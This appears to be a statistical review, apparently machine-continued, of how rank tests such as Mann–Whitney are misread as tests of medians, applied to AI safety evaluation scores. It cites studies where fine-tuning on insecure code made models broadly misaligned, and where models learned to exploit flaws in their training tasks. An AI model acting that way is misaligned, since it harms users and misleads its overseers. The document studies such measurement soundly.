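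The remaining two papers were about ethics committees and the cost of hospital care. About half of the committees with a fast-track system wanted two or three copies of the paperwork, while about half of the others wanted between 11 and 15. The paper reported that the fast-track committees required fewer copies but did not comment on the difference in shape between the two distributions. In the cost study, one group had a lower mean cost per patient (£582 against £611) but a far higher standard deviation (£808 against £475), which implies that it included a few very expensive patients. Hart notes that a t-test would have been more suitable if total spending was the main concern.

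Schlag's survey is more systematic. He collected all 32 papers that used the Mann–Whitney test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test in a list of leading economics journals from January 2014 to June 2015. In the abstract, he says that all 32 misused the tests to claim that one method was better than another. In the body of the paper he is slightly milder, setting aside one study whose data were not independent and one that used the test only to show high p-values. The other 30 drew conclusions about direction, and none of the 32 mentioned the location-shift assumption.

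He then reanalysed 42 comparisons from 22 of the papers, where possible choosing results that the original researchers had reported as significant. He applied tests designed to show the direction of a difference, including a test for medians that keeps its type I error rate at or below the nominal level when the medians are equal, at any sample size. At least one of these tests was significant in 20 of the 42 comparisons. The test for medians was significant in nine of the 22 comparisons with 15 or more observations in each sample.

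These figures don't prove that the other claims were false, because Schlag's tests allow for a much wider range of distributions and so need stronger evidence to reject. But the reanalysis does show that many of the published conclusions depended on an unstated assumption. In one data set of 36 matched pairs, Schlag found significant evidence both that the distributions differed and that their medians were the same.

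Textbooks probably explain part of this. In *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, a critique of how researchers compare search engines, Urbano (2026) reviewed 25 textbooks. Eighteen said that non-parametric methods avoid assumptions of some kind, and nine called the methods "distribution-free". Urbano criticizes the signed-rank test, which relies on symmetry instead of a location shift, so his error rates don't apply to the Mann–Whitney test. But he also describes researchers who find that their scores are not normal and switch to a rank test without asking what it assumes, and that habit is relevant to the Mann–Whitney test too.

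### The defence of the test

The 40% rejection rate in Fagerland and Sandvik's simulation is an error when the test is used to compare medians, but not under Mann and Whitney's own null hypothesis of identical distributions, because the distributions did differ. The 2012 article likewise describes the high rejection rates as power to detect that θ differs from 1/2, and calls the test efficient and useful for that purpose.

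Fay and Proschan make the general version of this argument, that one rule for rejecting can serve several pairs of hypotheses. They add that researchers often start with a loose question, such as which of two groups generally has the larger responses, and that either a t-test or a Mann–Whitney test could answer it. They call each set of assumptions a perspective and ask whether the rule is valid and consistent under it.

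By this argument, the p-value in the glucose trial is still valid. If pain had the same distribution at both sites, a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur about 1% of the time, so the trial is good evidence that the site makes a difference. An estimate of θ would show how often a thumb patient has more pain than an ear patient. *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter...* (Fay and Malinovsky, 2018) gives intervals for θ that agree with the test's result, so a researcher can report an effect size without changing the test.

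The argument does not justify the sentence "the median was lower (p = 0.01)". A reader might take the rule as a test of equal medians, but it is not a valid test of that hypothesis unless further assumptions hold. The argument also depends on researchers stating which hypothesis they mean, which the economists in Schlag's survey did not do.

The p-value is also unreliable as a test of θ = 1/2 when the spreads differ, because the test then uses the wrong variance. In Grendár's simulation of two distributions with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, the estimates of θ had a standard deviation of 0.0155, while the test's formula gives 0.0129. The Brunner–Munzel test and similar procedures replace that formula with an estimate that allows the distributions to differ.

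Researchers can still interpret the test as a comparison of medians if they assume that the two distributions differ only by a location shift. Schlag objects that he knows of no setting in which such a shift arises naturally. He also argues that no finite sample could confirm the assumption, because a departure too small to detect is enough to violate it. He adds that there are no mathematical results on what happens when the assumption is only approximately true.

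For particular distributions, though, the size of the error is easy to calculate. With the exponential distributions above, which have equal medians and standard deviations that differ by 10%, the test rejects about 5.5% of the time with 100 scores from each variant, 10% with 1,000 and 52% with 10,000. If the assumption of a shift is approximately right, it can therefore justify using the test to compare medians in a small study but not in a large one.

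## How do safety scores differ between model variants, and which tests do papers apply to them?

Safety scores published in 2026 differ between model variants in spread and shape as well as location. Fine-tuning that lowers a model's scores also spreads them out, and the safer variant often has nearly all its scores at the top of the scale.

### Lower scores are also more spread out

The clearest figures come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code. They then put eight open-ended questions to the model in three formats each, and a judge scored the responses from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). Four of the 24 prompts gave these means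 and standard deviations:

| Prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What is your one wish? | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 77.78 ± 32.26 |
| I feel bored | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 83.01 ± 28.90 |
| Three thoughts about humans and AIs | 100.00 ± 0.01 | 98.20 ± 3.69 |
| How do I make a quick buck? (template format) | 99.96 ± 0.31 | 73.73 ± 37.12 |

Safety training aims for the opposite change, but the statistical problem is the same. On all 24 prompts, the mean fell and the standard deviation rose. On the five prompts where the mean fell most, by 17 to 26 points, the standard deviation rose from at most 4.1 to between 22 and 37. If fine-tuning had only shifted the scores for the first prompt, every response would have scored 77.78 and the standard deviation would have stayed at zero.

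The mean and standard deviation also limit how many responses to that prompt can have stayed at 100. Let Y be the number of points by which a response falls short of 100. Y has a mean of 22.22 and a mean square of 32.26² + 22.22² = 1,534. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least 22.22²/1,534, or 32%, of responses fell short of 100, so at most 68% can have stayed there.

But the mean and standard deviation do not determine the median. If 68% of the responses score 100 and 32% score 31, the mean is about 78 and the standard deviation about 32. If 78% score 95 and 22% score 17, the mean and standard deviation are also about 78 and 32. The median is 100 in the first case and 95 in the second. If the original model always scored 100, θ is 0.34 in the first case and 0 in the second. When a paper publishes only means and standard deviations, readers therefore cannot work out what a rank test or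 a test of medians would find.

### When one variant always gets the top score

Suppose A scores 100 on every response, while B scores 100 on 80% of its responses and lower on the rest. Both medians are 100. B never scores higher than A, and the two tie in 80% of pairs, so θ is half of 0.8, or 0.40.

The Mann–Whitney test easily detects this difference, but a test of medians would not, because the medians are equal. With 50 scores from each variant, 10 of B's would typically be below 100. U is then 3.3 null standard deviations below nm/2, after correcting for ties, and the p-value is about 0.001.

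Here the Mann–Whitney test is almost the same as comparing the shares of responses that score 100. The standard test for two proportions, applied to 50 out of 50 and 40 out of 50, also gives 3.3 standard deviations. Each test's p-value is the same whether the ten lower responses all scored 99, which would make B's mean 99.8, or all scored 0, which would make it 80.

A ceiling also makes a rank test's result depend on how researchers record the scores. Some of the standard deviations in the emergent-misalignment data are only 0.01. If a hundred scores were whole numbers, even one 99 among ninety-nine 100s would give a standard deviation of about 0.1. The scores must therefore have decimals, probably because the researchers averaged over the numbers the judge might have given. A rank test counts 99.99 against 100 as a full loss, the same as 0 against 100. Rounding the scores before ranking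 them turns these tiny differences into ties.

### Round numbers and two peaks

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to related prompts or in repeated samples, usually with its own outputs as the target. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models that earlier fine-tuning had made misaligned. They counted a response as misaligned if GPT-4o gave it an alignment score below 30 out of 100. To find out whether the choice of 30 mattered, they recalculated the results at five thresholds, using about 500,000 responses from 20 evaluations before consistency training and 75 after it:

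| Threshold | Average change in the misaligned share (percentage points) | Runs in which the share fell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.6 | 98.7% |
| 25 | −4.3 | 97.3% |
| 30 | −4.3 | 97.3% |
| 35 | −6.7 | 96.0% |
| 40 | −6.7 | 96.0% |

Africa and Mani conclude that the training mainly removed borderline responses, with scores between 20 and 40, rather than shifting all scores evenly. The larger effect at the higher threshold does not prove this, because an even shift could also produce it. If every score rose by Δ, the share below a threshold would fall by the share of original scores that lay less than Δ below it. The change would therefore be small at 20 and large at 40 if few responses had originally scored just under 20 and more had scored just under 40.

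The identical rows are better evidence against a shift, because they suggest that the judge hardly ever gave scores from 25 to 29 or from 35 to 39 and mostly used round numbers such as 20 and 30. Such scores move in steps of ten, and a response already at 100 cannot move up. Of the 6.7-point fall, 1.6 points came from scores below 20, 2.7 from scores of 20 to 24 and 2.4 from scores of 30 to 34. Whether the worst responses improved less than the others depends on how many responses were in each band before training.

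In the table, the misaligned share fell at every threshold in at least 96% of runs. If the improvement extended over the whole scale, the scores after training would be stochastically larger, which is the alternative Mann and Whitney considered. θ and the medians could not then indicate opposite changes, although the medians could still be equal. The test would also be extremely sensitive with about 5,400 responses per evaluation. For two continuous samples of that size, it rejects when the estimate of θ is above 0.511 or below 0.489.

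Some score distributions have a peak at each end. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 open models on five safety benchmarks. One benchmark, HEx-PHI, rates responses to harmful instructions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). The mean rating was 2.5, but the ratings were concentrated at the two ends of the scale. The 13 models included three whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse, so the two peaks may partly reflect differences between models.

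In the extreme case, every response receives either the top or the bottom score. Let p be the share at the top, with a subscript for the variant. B scores higher with probability p_B(1 − p_A) and lower with probability p_A(1 − p_B), so

θ = ½ + ½(p_B − p_A)

The difference between the means is also proportional to p_B − p_A, so the Mann–Whitney test, the t-test and a test of two proportions all test whether the two shares are equal. Comparing medians can give a very different result. If 51% of A's responses and 49% of B's are at the top of the scale, the medians are at opposite ends, although θ is 0.49. If B's share is instead 99%, the medians are equal and θ is 0.74.

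Safety scores can fall sharply for some responses and less for the rest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compared GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code with GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code. On eight open-ended questions, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's responses scored below 30 out of 100, compared with 0.2% of the secure-code model's. The mean scores were 84.1 and 95.7, respectively.

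The very low scores cannot explain the whole gap. The insecure-code model's mean is 15.9 points below 100, and these scores would account for only 7.5 of those points even if they were all 0. The remaining responses must account for at least 8.4 points, about twice the secure-code model's entire shortfall of 4.3. Fine-tuning on insecure code thus produced a tail of very bad responses and also lowered the scores of more ordinary ones.

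### The judge affects the shape

The distribution of scores for the same responses can depend on the judge. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini score the same 100 sentence completions from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of them, while Haiku gave those scores to 39%.

These percentages are not typical of ordinary test data, because the researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of low-, middle- and high-scoring completions. They probably went by Haiku's scores, since Haiku was their main judge. If so, about a third of the sample had to score in the middle range, which limited Haiku's extreme scores to about two-thirds of the sample, still well above 39%.

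The judges differed in how widely they spread their scores, and they also disagreed about which completions were safer. The rank correlation between their scores was only 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order. If they had differed only in spread, the Mann–Whitney test would have given the same result with either judge, apart from the effect of ties. The gap in mean score between completions from insecure-code and secure-code models was 1.04 points with Haiku and 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini.

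Khan and Hadfield-Menell found even larger differences. They generated one response to each prompt from each model and scored it with the methods of all five benchmarks, so sampling could not cause differences between scorers. On the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own scorer rated 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four rated between 12% and 45% unsafe. The median verdict was therefore "unsafe" only with the benchmark's own scorer.

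One scorer rated nearly everything unsafe, which left models little room to differ, and the researchers excluded it from their model comparisons. Some models fine-tuned for finance or medicine moved six to nine places in a ranking of 13 when the prompts and scorers changed. A claim that one variant's scores are higher, whether based on a mean, a median or θ, is therefore a claim about scores from a particular scorer.

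### Scores from reward models

Reward-model scores often have no ceiling, so a location shift is at least possible, and an idealized form of training produces one. A common training method maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a penalty for departing from the original model. Its ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

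Suppose the rewards for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the normal curve by exp(r/β) gives another normal curve with the same σ and a mean of μ + σ²/β. Because only the location changes, the Mann–Whitney test would compare the medians correctly.

The result depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution. If rewards are exponential with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 2, training keeps them exponential but doubles the standard deviation to 2. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the weights exp(r/β) have an infinite total, so the ideal solution does not exist. Other training methods change the spread even when rewards are normal. For example, sampling four responses and keeping the one with the highest reward raises the mean by 1.03 standard deviations and reduces the standard deviation by 30%.

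Even if the scores for each prompt only shift, the pooled distribution can change shape, because the shift is σ²/β and prompts with more variable rewards therefore move further. The calculation also assumes that evaluators use the same reward model that was used in training. A different one may rank the responses differently.

The heaviness of the tails in practice therefore matters. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work for the claim that heavy tails occur in reward-model scores, and show that the KL penalty can fail when they do. In several of their experiments, they create heavy tails by transforming the rewards or adding noise to them. The original rewards may therefore have had lighter tails, but this is weak evidence about reward models in general.

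One of their methods is a power transformation that makes extreme rewards more extreme without changing their order, so it might change the result of a t-test but not that of a Mann–Whitney test. This is an advantage of rank tests when the scale of the scores is arbitrary, and it doesn't depend on interpreting these tests as tests of medians.

### How researchers choose and word their tests

A few papers can show how AI researchers choose tests, but not how often they misread them. Many safety papers may not use a test at all. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 papers on safety evaluation. Only 10% used statistical methods to analyse the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful response. The researchers counted measures such as precision and recall as statistical methods.

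In their own study, they used the Mann–Whitney test to compare harm ratings from 1 to 5, both between models and between versions of a prompt given to one model. They justify this by saying that the ratings form an ordered scale and that the data are "non-parametric". An ordered scale is a good reason to use ranks, because ranks do not assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. But the term "non-parametric" applies to methods, not data, and means that they do not assume a particular family of distributions.

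A more serious problem is that their hypotheses concern the attack success rate, which the Mann–Whitney test does not compare when there are five ratings. Suppose higher scores are safer and scores of 3 or below count as failures. If A scores 5 on 90% of responses and 1 on the rest, while B scores 4 on 90% and 1 on the rest, both fail 10% of the time. Yet θ is about 0.10, so the test would reject the null hypothesis even with small samples. Machado and colleagues also used a judge that labels responses only as safe or unsafe, and reported similar results. With two labels, the formula above applies and the test does compare the shares of unsafe responses.

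Scores bunched at one end of the scale can lead researchers to change their planned tests. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, a psychology study rather than a safety evaluation, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate probabilities about doctors and nurses. They had planned to use t-tests, but the models put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials, and the answers failed a normality test in every condition. Vitali and Banaji switched to the Mann–Whitney and signed-rank tests, and also ran the planned t-tests, which gave the same outcomes.

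Reporting both analyses was sensible, but failing a normality test is a poor reason to switch to a rank test. With 105 responses per cell, a t-test does not need individual answers to be normal. A rank test also cannot recover the information lost when nearly all answers are the same. Judge scores with a ceiling are never normal, so with enough data they will always fail a normality test. Researchers who switch whenever that happens are therefore most likely to use the Mann–Whitney test in large samples, where reading it as a test of medians is most dangerous.

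Vitali and Banaji also report an effect size, the rank-biserial correlation, which equals 2θ − 1. In one comparison, Claude gave a probability of exactly 1.00 in all 210 sessions with one order of questions, and a median of 0.95 with the other order. The correlation was 0.74, so θ was 0.87 in favour of the first order. Since every answer in the first order was 1.00, the highest possible probability, 26% of the answers in the other order must have been 1.00 too. The medians also differ, but unlike the effect size, they don't show how often the answers differed.

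The confusion about medians also affects the signed-rank test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used it to compare pre-trained models with fine-tuned ones, question by question, and headed the result "The median scores are usually different". If the differences are symmetric, the signed-rank test concerns the median of the differences, not the difference between the medians. Their explanation is more accurate than the heading because it refers to the median difference between pairs. They also tested whether the standard deviations had changed, which few comparisons of averages do. At the 1% level, they found a change in the means in 15 of 28 comparisons and in the standard deviations in 13.

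Other researchers avoid rank tests. Schreiber and Goldstein compared mean scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, and then tested the share of responses that scored below 3 out of 10. The two methods agreed on whether the difference was significant in all 23 comparisons, and in 22 after correcting for multiple comparisons. We would expect them to agree when the change in the mean comes largely from responses at the bottom of the scale, but not when training mainly changes scores above 3.

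Africa and Mani counted the training runs in which the share of misaligned responses fell, and tested whether the proportion of such runs differed from 50%. For emergent misalignment, the share fell in 115 of 160 runs. This method doesn't assume the scores have a particular shape, and it treats each run, not each response, as an observation, but it ignores the size of the change.

Developers' reports may compare variants less formally. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model handles harmful requests comparably to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and better resists malicious instructions hidden in data. It also says the model's stated awareness of being tested is "significantly higher" than in earlier models. The summary gives no p-values or effect sizes, so "significantly" may just mean "much".

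For automated tests of chemical and biological risk, Anthropic evaluated several snapshots of the model from different points in training, along with a version without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. This is reasonable for estimating the most a model can do, but it would be misleading for comparing two variants with different numbers of snapshots, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five snapshots are equally capable and their measurement errors are independent and normal, the highest score exceeds the true value by an average of 1.16 standard errors.

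## What counts as an independent observation when training runs are compared?

The Mann–Whitney test assumes that scores are independent, meaning that knowing one score doesn't help predict another. But safety scores come in nested groups. Responses to the same prompt tend to receive similar scores, prompts on the same topic tend to resemble each other, and all of a model's responses depend on a single training run. The number of independent observations therefore depends on the claim being tested.

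### Three claims from the same scores

Suppose one model from variant A and one from variant B each answer 100 prompts 20 times. The prompts cover ten topics, with ten prompts on each. Each model has 2,000 scores, but they count differently for different claims:

| Claim | Independent unit | Number per variant |
|---|---|---|
| These two models differ on these 100 prompts | Response | 2,000 |
| These two models differ on prompts of this kind | Prompt, or topic if prompts on a topic behave alike | 100, or 10 |
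| One training procedure produces safer models than the other | Training run | 1 |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers sample or manipulate independently. Counting anything smaller as an independent observation is pseudoreplication.

If only these 100 prompts matter, the 20 responses to a prompt are independent draws from the model. Usually, though, the prompts stand for the many others that users might write, and responses to the same prompt then count as correlated. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much this correlation increases the variance of the mean, the design effect 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 responses per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so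 2,000 responses estimate the mean about as precisely as 300 independent ones. More responses to the same 100 prompts could never raise that 300 above 100/0.3, or about 333.

The number of responses can far exceed the number of independent observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports one set of 5,200 judged responses that came from only 8 distinct questions, and another of 2,100 that came from 83. Treating the responses as independent leaves the estimate unchanged but makes its standard error too small, so the mistake is hard to notice. Nadaf therefore averages within each prompt before doing any test.

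The choice of topics can affect scores more than the choice of prompts. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested models on question answering in several languages, which play the same role as topics here. For Gemma 2 9B, average scores differed between languages with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Within a language, the choice of questions contributed a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, and resampling the answers contributed 0.74. More questions in the same languages would hardly improve an estimate meant to cover other languages.

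A claim about a training procedure needs repeated training runs. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a model artifact, the model that one run produced, from the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds so that other researchers could study the procedure.

### Two variants, one set of prompts

When both variants answer the same prompts, a difficult prompt tends to lower both scores. The Mann–Whitney test does not take this link into account. Suppose A scores 10, 20, 30, ..., 80 on eight prompts, and B scores 2 points higher on each. The test compares every A score with every B score. B is higher in 36 of these 64 pairs, and the p-value is about 0.7, even though a prompt-by-prompt comparison shows B ahead on all eight prompts.

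The Mann–Whitney test treats differences between prompts as noise, although they affect both variants alike and largely cancel. In large samples with one response per prompt, if the two variants have the same score distribution, the true variance of U is 1 − r times the variance the test assumes, where r is the rank correlation between the variants' scores on the same prompt. If r is 0.5, a test at a nominal 5% rejects only about 0.6% of the time, and it misses many real differences. With several responses per prompt, the test can instead reject too often. If B is better on some prompts and worse on others, the test treats each extra response as new, independent evidence, although it partly repeats the same prompt's advantage.

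Paired tests start from the difference, B minus A, on each prompt, after averaging any repeated responses. All three tests below assume that the prompts are independent:

| Test | What it uses | Null hypothesis | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The size of each difference | The mean difference is zero | The average difference is roughly normal, as it usually is with many prompts |
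| Sign test | Only the direction | B is as likely to score higher as lower | None |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The direction, and the rank of the size | The differences are symmetric around zero | Symmetry, if the result is to concern the median difference |

The signed-rank test sorts the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. Penn State's *Lesson 20* lists it and the sign test as tests "for a median". With paired scores, this is the median of the differences, which can disagree with the difference of the medians even in three pairs:

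| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| B's score | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Difference | +50 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

B's median is 10 points higher than A's, but the median difference is 10 points in A's favour. The three tests also look at these numbers differently. The mean difference is +10, which favours B. A wins on two prompts out of three, so the sign test leans towards A. For the signed-rank test, the large difference has rank 3 and the two small ones share ranks 1 and 2, so each side has a total of 3 and the result is even. (Three pairs are far too few for any of these rank tests to reject.)

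If the differences are not distributed symmetrically, the signed-rank test can reject even when the median difference is zero. Suppose half the differences are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and half between 0 and 5. The test in effect checks whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is positive with probability 1/2. Here that probability is 0.70, so with enough prompts the test will almost always reject. Safety training could easily produce such differences by greatly improving the worst responses and slightly lowering the scores of others.

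The sign test usually drops prompts on which the variants score the same. If 90 of 100 prompts are tied and B wins nine of the other ten, the p-value is 0.02, but B did better on only 9% of the prompts. The paired t-test keeps the ties and tests the average change, which is often what an evaluator wants to know. Nadaf instead uses a sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the signs of the per-prompt differences 10,000 times and counts how often the mean difference is at least as large as the observed one. This test doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, but its null hypothesis is again that they are symmetric around zero.

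### Six models and fifteen comparisons

Evaluations often compare more than two models, and every extra comparison is another chance of a false rejection. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The questions formed 14 clusters, one for each subject. Answers were right or wrong, unlike graded safety scores, but the same problems of pairing and clustering arise. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%, and six models make 15 pairs:

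| Analysis | Pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|
| Tests that ignore the shared questions | 5 of 15 |
| Paired tests | 5 of 15 |
| Paired tests, corrected for 15 comparisons | 3 of 15 |
| Model with subject and question effects, corrected | 2 of 15 |

Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 to 1.3 percentage points, which didn't change the number of significant pairs. The reduction was modest because the correlation between the models' answers was only a little under 0.4.

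The correction for multiple comparisons did change it. The Bonferroni method divides the nominal level by the number of tests, so each of the 15 pairs needs a p-value of at most 0.0033. Holm's method applies that limit to the smallest p-value, 0.05/14 to the next, and so on until a test fails. Each method left three pairs significant. In a simulation with four equally good models, six uncorrected tests produced at least one false rejection 19% of the time, against 4% with Bonferroni. In the last analysis, one of the three pairs narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0034. This is a reason to treat the claim about that pair as borderline rather than choose the analysis that supports it.

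Clustering had less effect on these comparisons than it can have on a single model's average. In another simulation, Mandujano Reyes found that the correct standard error of such an average was 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored clusters. But a hard subject lowers every model's score, so much of its effect cancels when two models are compared. The analysis assumes that each subject has the same effect on all six models, so that the effect cancels completely. If one model is better at law and another at physics, their ranking depends on the mix of subjects, and this analysis can't show whether the ranking would hold for new subjects.

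Testing that would mean comparing the models subject by subject, with only 14 observations. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual cluster-corrected standard errors. It gives a type I error rate of 8% to 12% for a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 clusters.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together for multiple comparisons. Nadaf's rule is that a family consists of tests "among which one could have chosen a winner". If a developer tests a new variant on ten safety benchmarks and reports the one that improved, all ten tests form a family. A developer who names a single main benchmark in advance doesn't need to correct that test for the others.

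### One run per procedure is not enough

All the comparisons in that study are between particular models. To compare training procedures, let σ_run be the standard deviation of the average score from one run to the next, and σ the standard deviation of the responses within a run. With R runs per variant and n independent responses from each, the difference between the two variants' averages has variance

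2(σ_run²/R + σ²/(Rn))

Collecting more responses shrinks only the second term. Suppose that two procedures are equally good on average, scores run from 0 to 100, σ_run is 3 and σ is 30. If an evaluator trains one model with each procedure and uses a test that allows only for variation between responses, the test rejects 17% of the time with 100 responses per model, 55% with 1,000 and 85% with 10,000. The two models do differ, and the rejections are usually correct about them, but it would be wrong to conclude that one procedure is better on average.

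A run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points is plausible but not universal. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless data, repeating each setting five times with different seeds. They then measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, two models trained in the same way fulfilled 73% and 82%.

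Some of this gap came from random sampling of the models' responses, not from training. With 440 prompts, sampling alone could give five identical models an average range of up to about 4.6 points. The example is also the largest gap among about 20 combinations of model, data and training length, so the typical gap was smaller.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared sources of variation across 150 small models. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different seeds. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse harmful requests, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain (the 95% interval for the pretraining run is 16% to 59%), but about half the variance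 came from chance differences between runs on the same data. Most developers would repeat only the safety training, which captures the smallest share of the variance. Those repeats support a claim about the procedure on one base model, and the benefit might differ on another.

Other differences are much larger than the variation between seeds. *DACE* (2026) trains an attacking and a defending model against each other and compares the result with another method, MAGIC, using three runs of each. On one benchmark, the average share of successful attacks differed by 12.8 percentage points, and the standard deviations between runs were 1.6 and 0.7. But for compliance with harmless requests and for instruction following, the paper describes any ordering of the two methods as noise. A single run of each method would have given a ranking on every measure, but no way to tell which rankings were noise.

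Some papers use substitutes for retraining that need less compute. *SHARD* (2026) resamples responses from one trained model, and says this does not replace training with several seeds. *HARC* (2026) trains its own method three times but each competing method only once, so the competing methods' variation between runs is unknown.

### Rank tests across training runs

The simplest valid way to compare two training procedures is to reduce each run to one number, such as its average score, and test those numbers. Runs with separate seeds are independent, so the Mann–Whitney test is suitable if the question is whether one procedure's runs tend to score higher.

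In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) used the Mann–Whitney test with each training run as one observation. They trained ten image generators on clean data and ten on data they had altered, each with its own seed, and compared the two sets of ten values. They correctly interpreted the test as a check of stochastic superiority. Each model took four to eight days to train on one graphics processor, which explains why such designs are rare.

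With few runs, the test has a hard limit. If every run of B scores higher than every run of A, no result could be more extreme in B's favour, and the opposite result is equally extreme. The smallest two-sided p-value is therefore 2 divided by the number of ways to split the runs into two groups:

| Runs per variant | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
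| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per variant, the Mann–Whitney test can never reject at the 5% level. The 12.8-point difference in *DACE* is about 13 standard errors, and Welch's t-test gives a p-value of roughly 0.001, but the Mann–Whitney p-value is 0.10. The t-test can use the size of the gap, but it assumes that run averages are approximately normal, which can't be confirmed with three runs. Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more runs. With 15 comparisons, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0033, and the Mann–Whitney test needs at least six runs per variant to get below it.

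In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a difference between two training methods with only nine runs. They studied models that learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks, and tested whether first training a model on documents that present this as acceptable would keep it from becoming more broadly misaligned. The documents increased misalignment. On a scale where higher means more misaligned, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A permutation test, which compares the observed difference in means with the difference under every possible split of the nine scores into groups of four and five, gave a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008. A two-sided Mann–Whitney test would give 2/126, or 0.016, because it also counts the split that puts the four lowest scores in the group of four. The error bars in the main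 figure pool the evaluation samples from all runs, which Jose and Stastny acknowledge can understate the variation between runs, but their appendix shows every run separately.

A large p-value from a few runs is weak evidence that two procedures are equally safe. When Mohus and colleagues compared how often one facial feature appeared in the generated images, they got a p-value of 0.315 and concluded that the null hypothesis "holds". With ten runs per group, that p-value corresponds to a θ estimate of about 0.36 or 0.64, with a standard error of about 0.13. The test would have rejected the null hypothesis only if the estimate had been at most 0.23 or at least 0.77. Nadaf recommends that researchers support a claim of no important difference with an equivalence test, in which they first decide what range of differences would be too small to matter and then check whether the whole confidence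 interval lies within it.

Runs can also be paired. Sellam and colleagues describe one design in which each pretrained model is the starting point for both variants, so its peculiarities affect both and partly cancel. With R pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value of a sign test or signed-rank test is 2/2^R, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. Pairing can make the difference between variants clearer, but a rank test then needs more runs before it can reject the null hypothesis.

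Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap to account for the choice of prompts as well as seeds. It repeatedly draws both seeds and test items with replacement and recalculates the difference each time. *SafeEvo* (2026) resamples only its 159 prompts, which holds the trained models fixed, although it also reports four training seeds per condition. The Multi-Bootstrap still needs a reasonable number of runs. With three, resampling understates the standard error due to seeds by about 18% on average, because the variance among resampled runs is only two-thirds of the usual estimate.

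Sälevä and colleagues cite Steven Bethard's argument that researchers should optimize the seed like any other training setting, rather than treat it as random variation. This makes sense for a developer who trains several models and releases the best one. But selection is then part of the procedure, so a fair comparison would train the same number of models for each variant, score the winners on a fresh set of prompts, and repeat the whole process.

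## Does a corrected rank test solve the problem?

A corrected rank test handles unequal spread, but it still doesn't test medians. The Brunner–Munzel test and similar tests estimate the sampling variance of θ from the data, so they remain valid tests of θ = 1/2 when one variant's scores are more spread out than the other's. Two distributions with equal medians can still have a θ other than 1/2, and with enough data the corrected tests will then reject θ = 1/2.

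### The Brunner–Munzel test, step by step

The Behrens–Fisher problem is how to compare two means without assuming equal variances. Brunner and Munzel (2000) solved the equivalent problem for θ in *The Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem*. Oku compares their test to Welch's t-test, which corrects the ordinary t-test in the same way.

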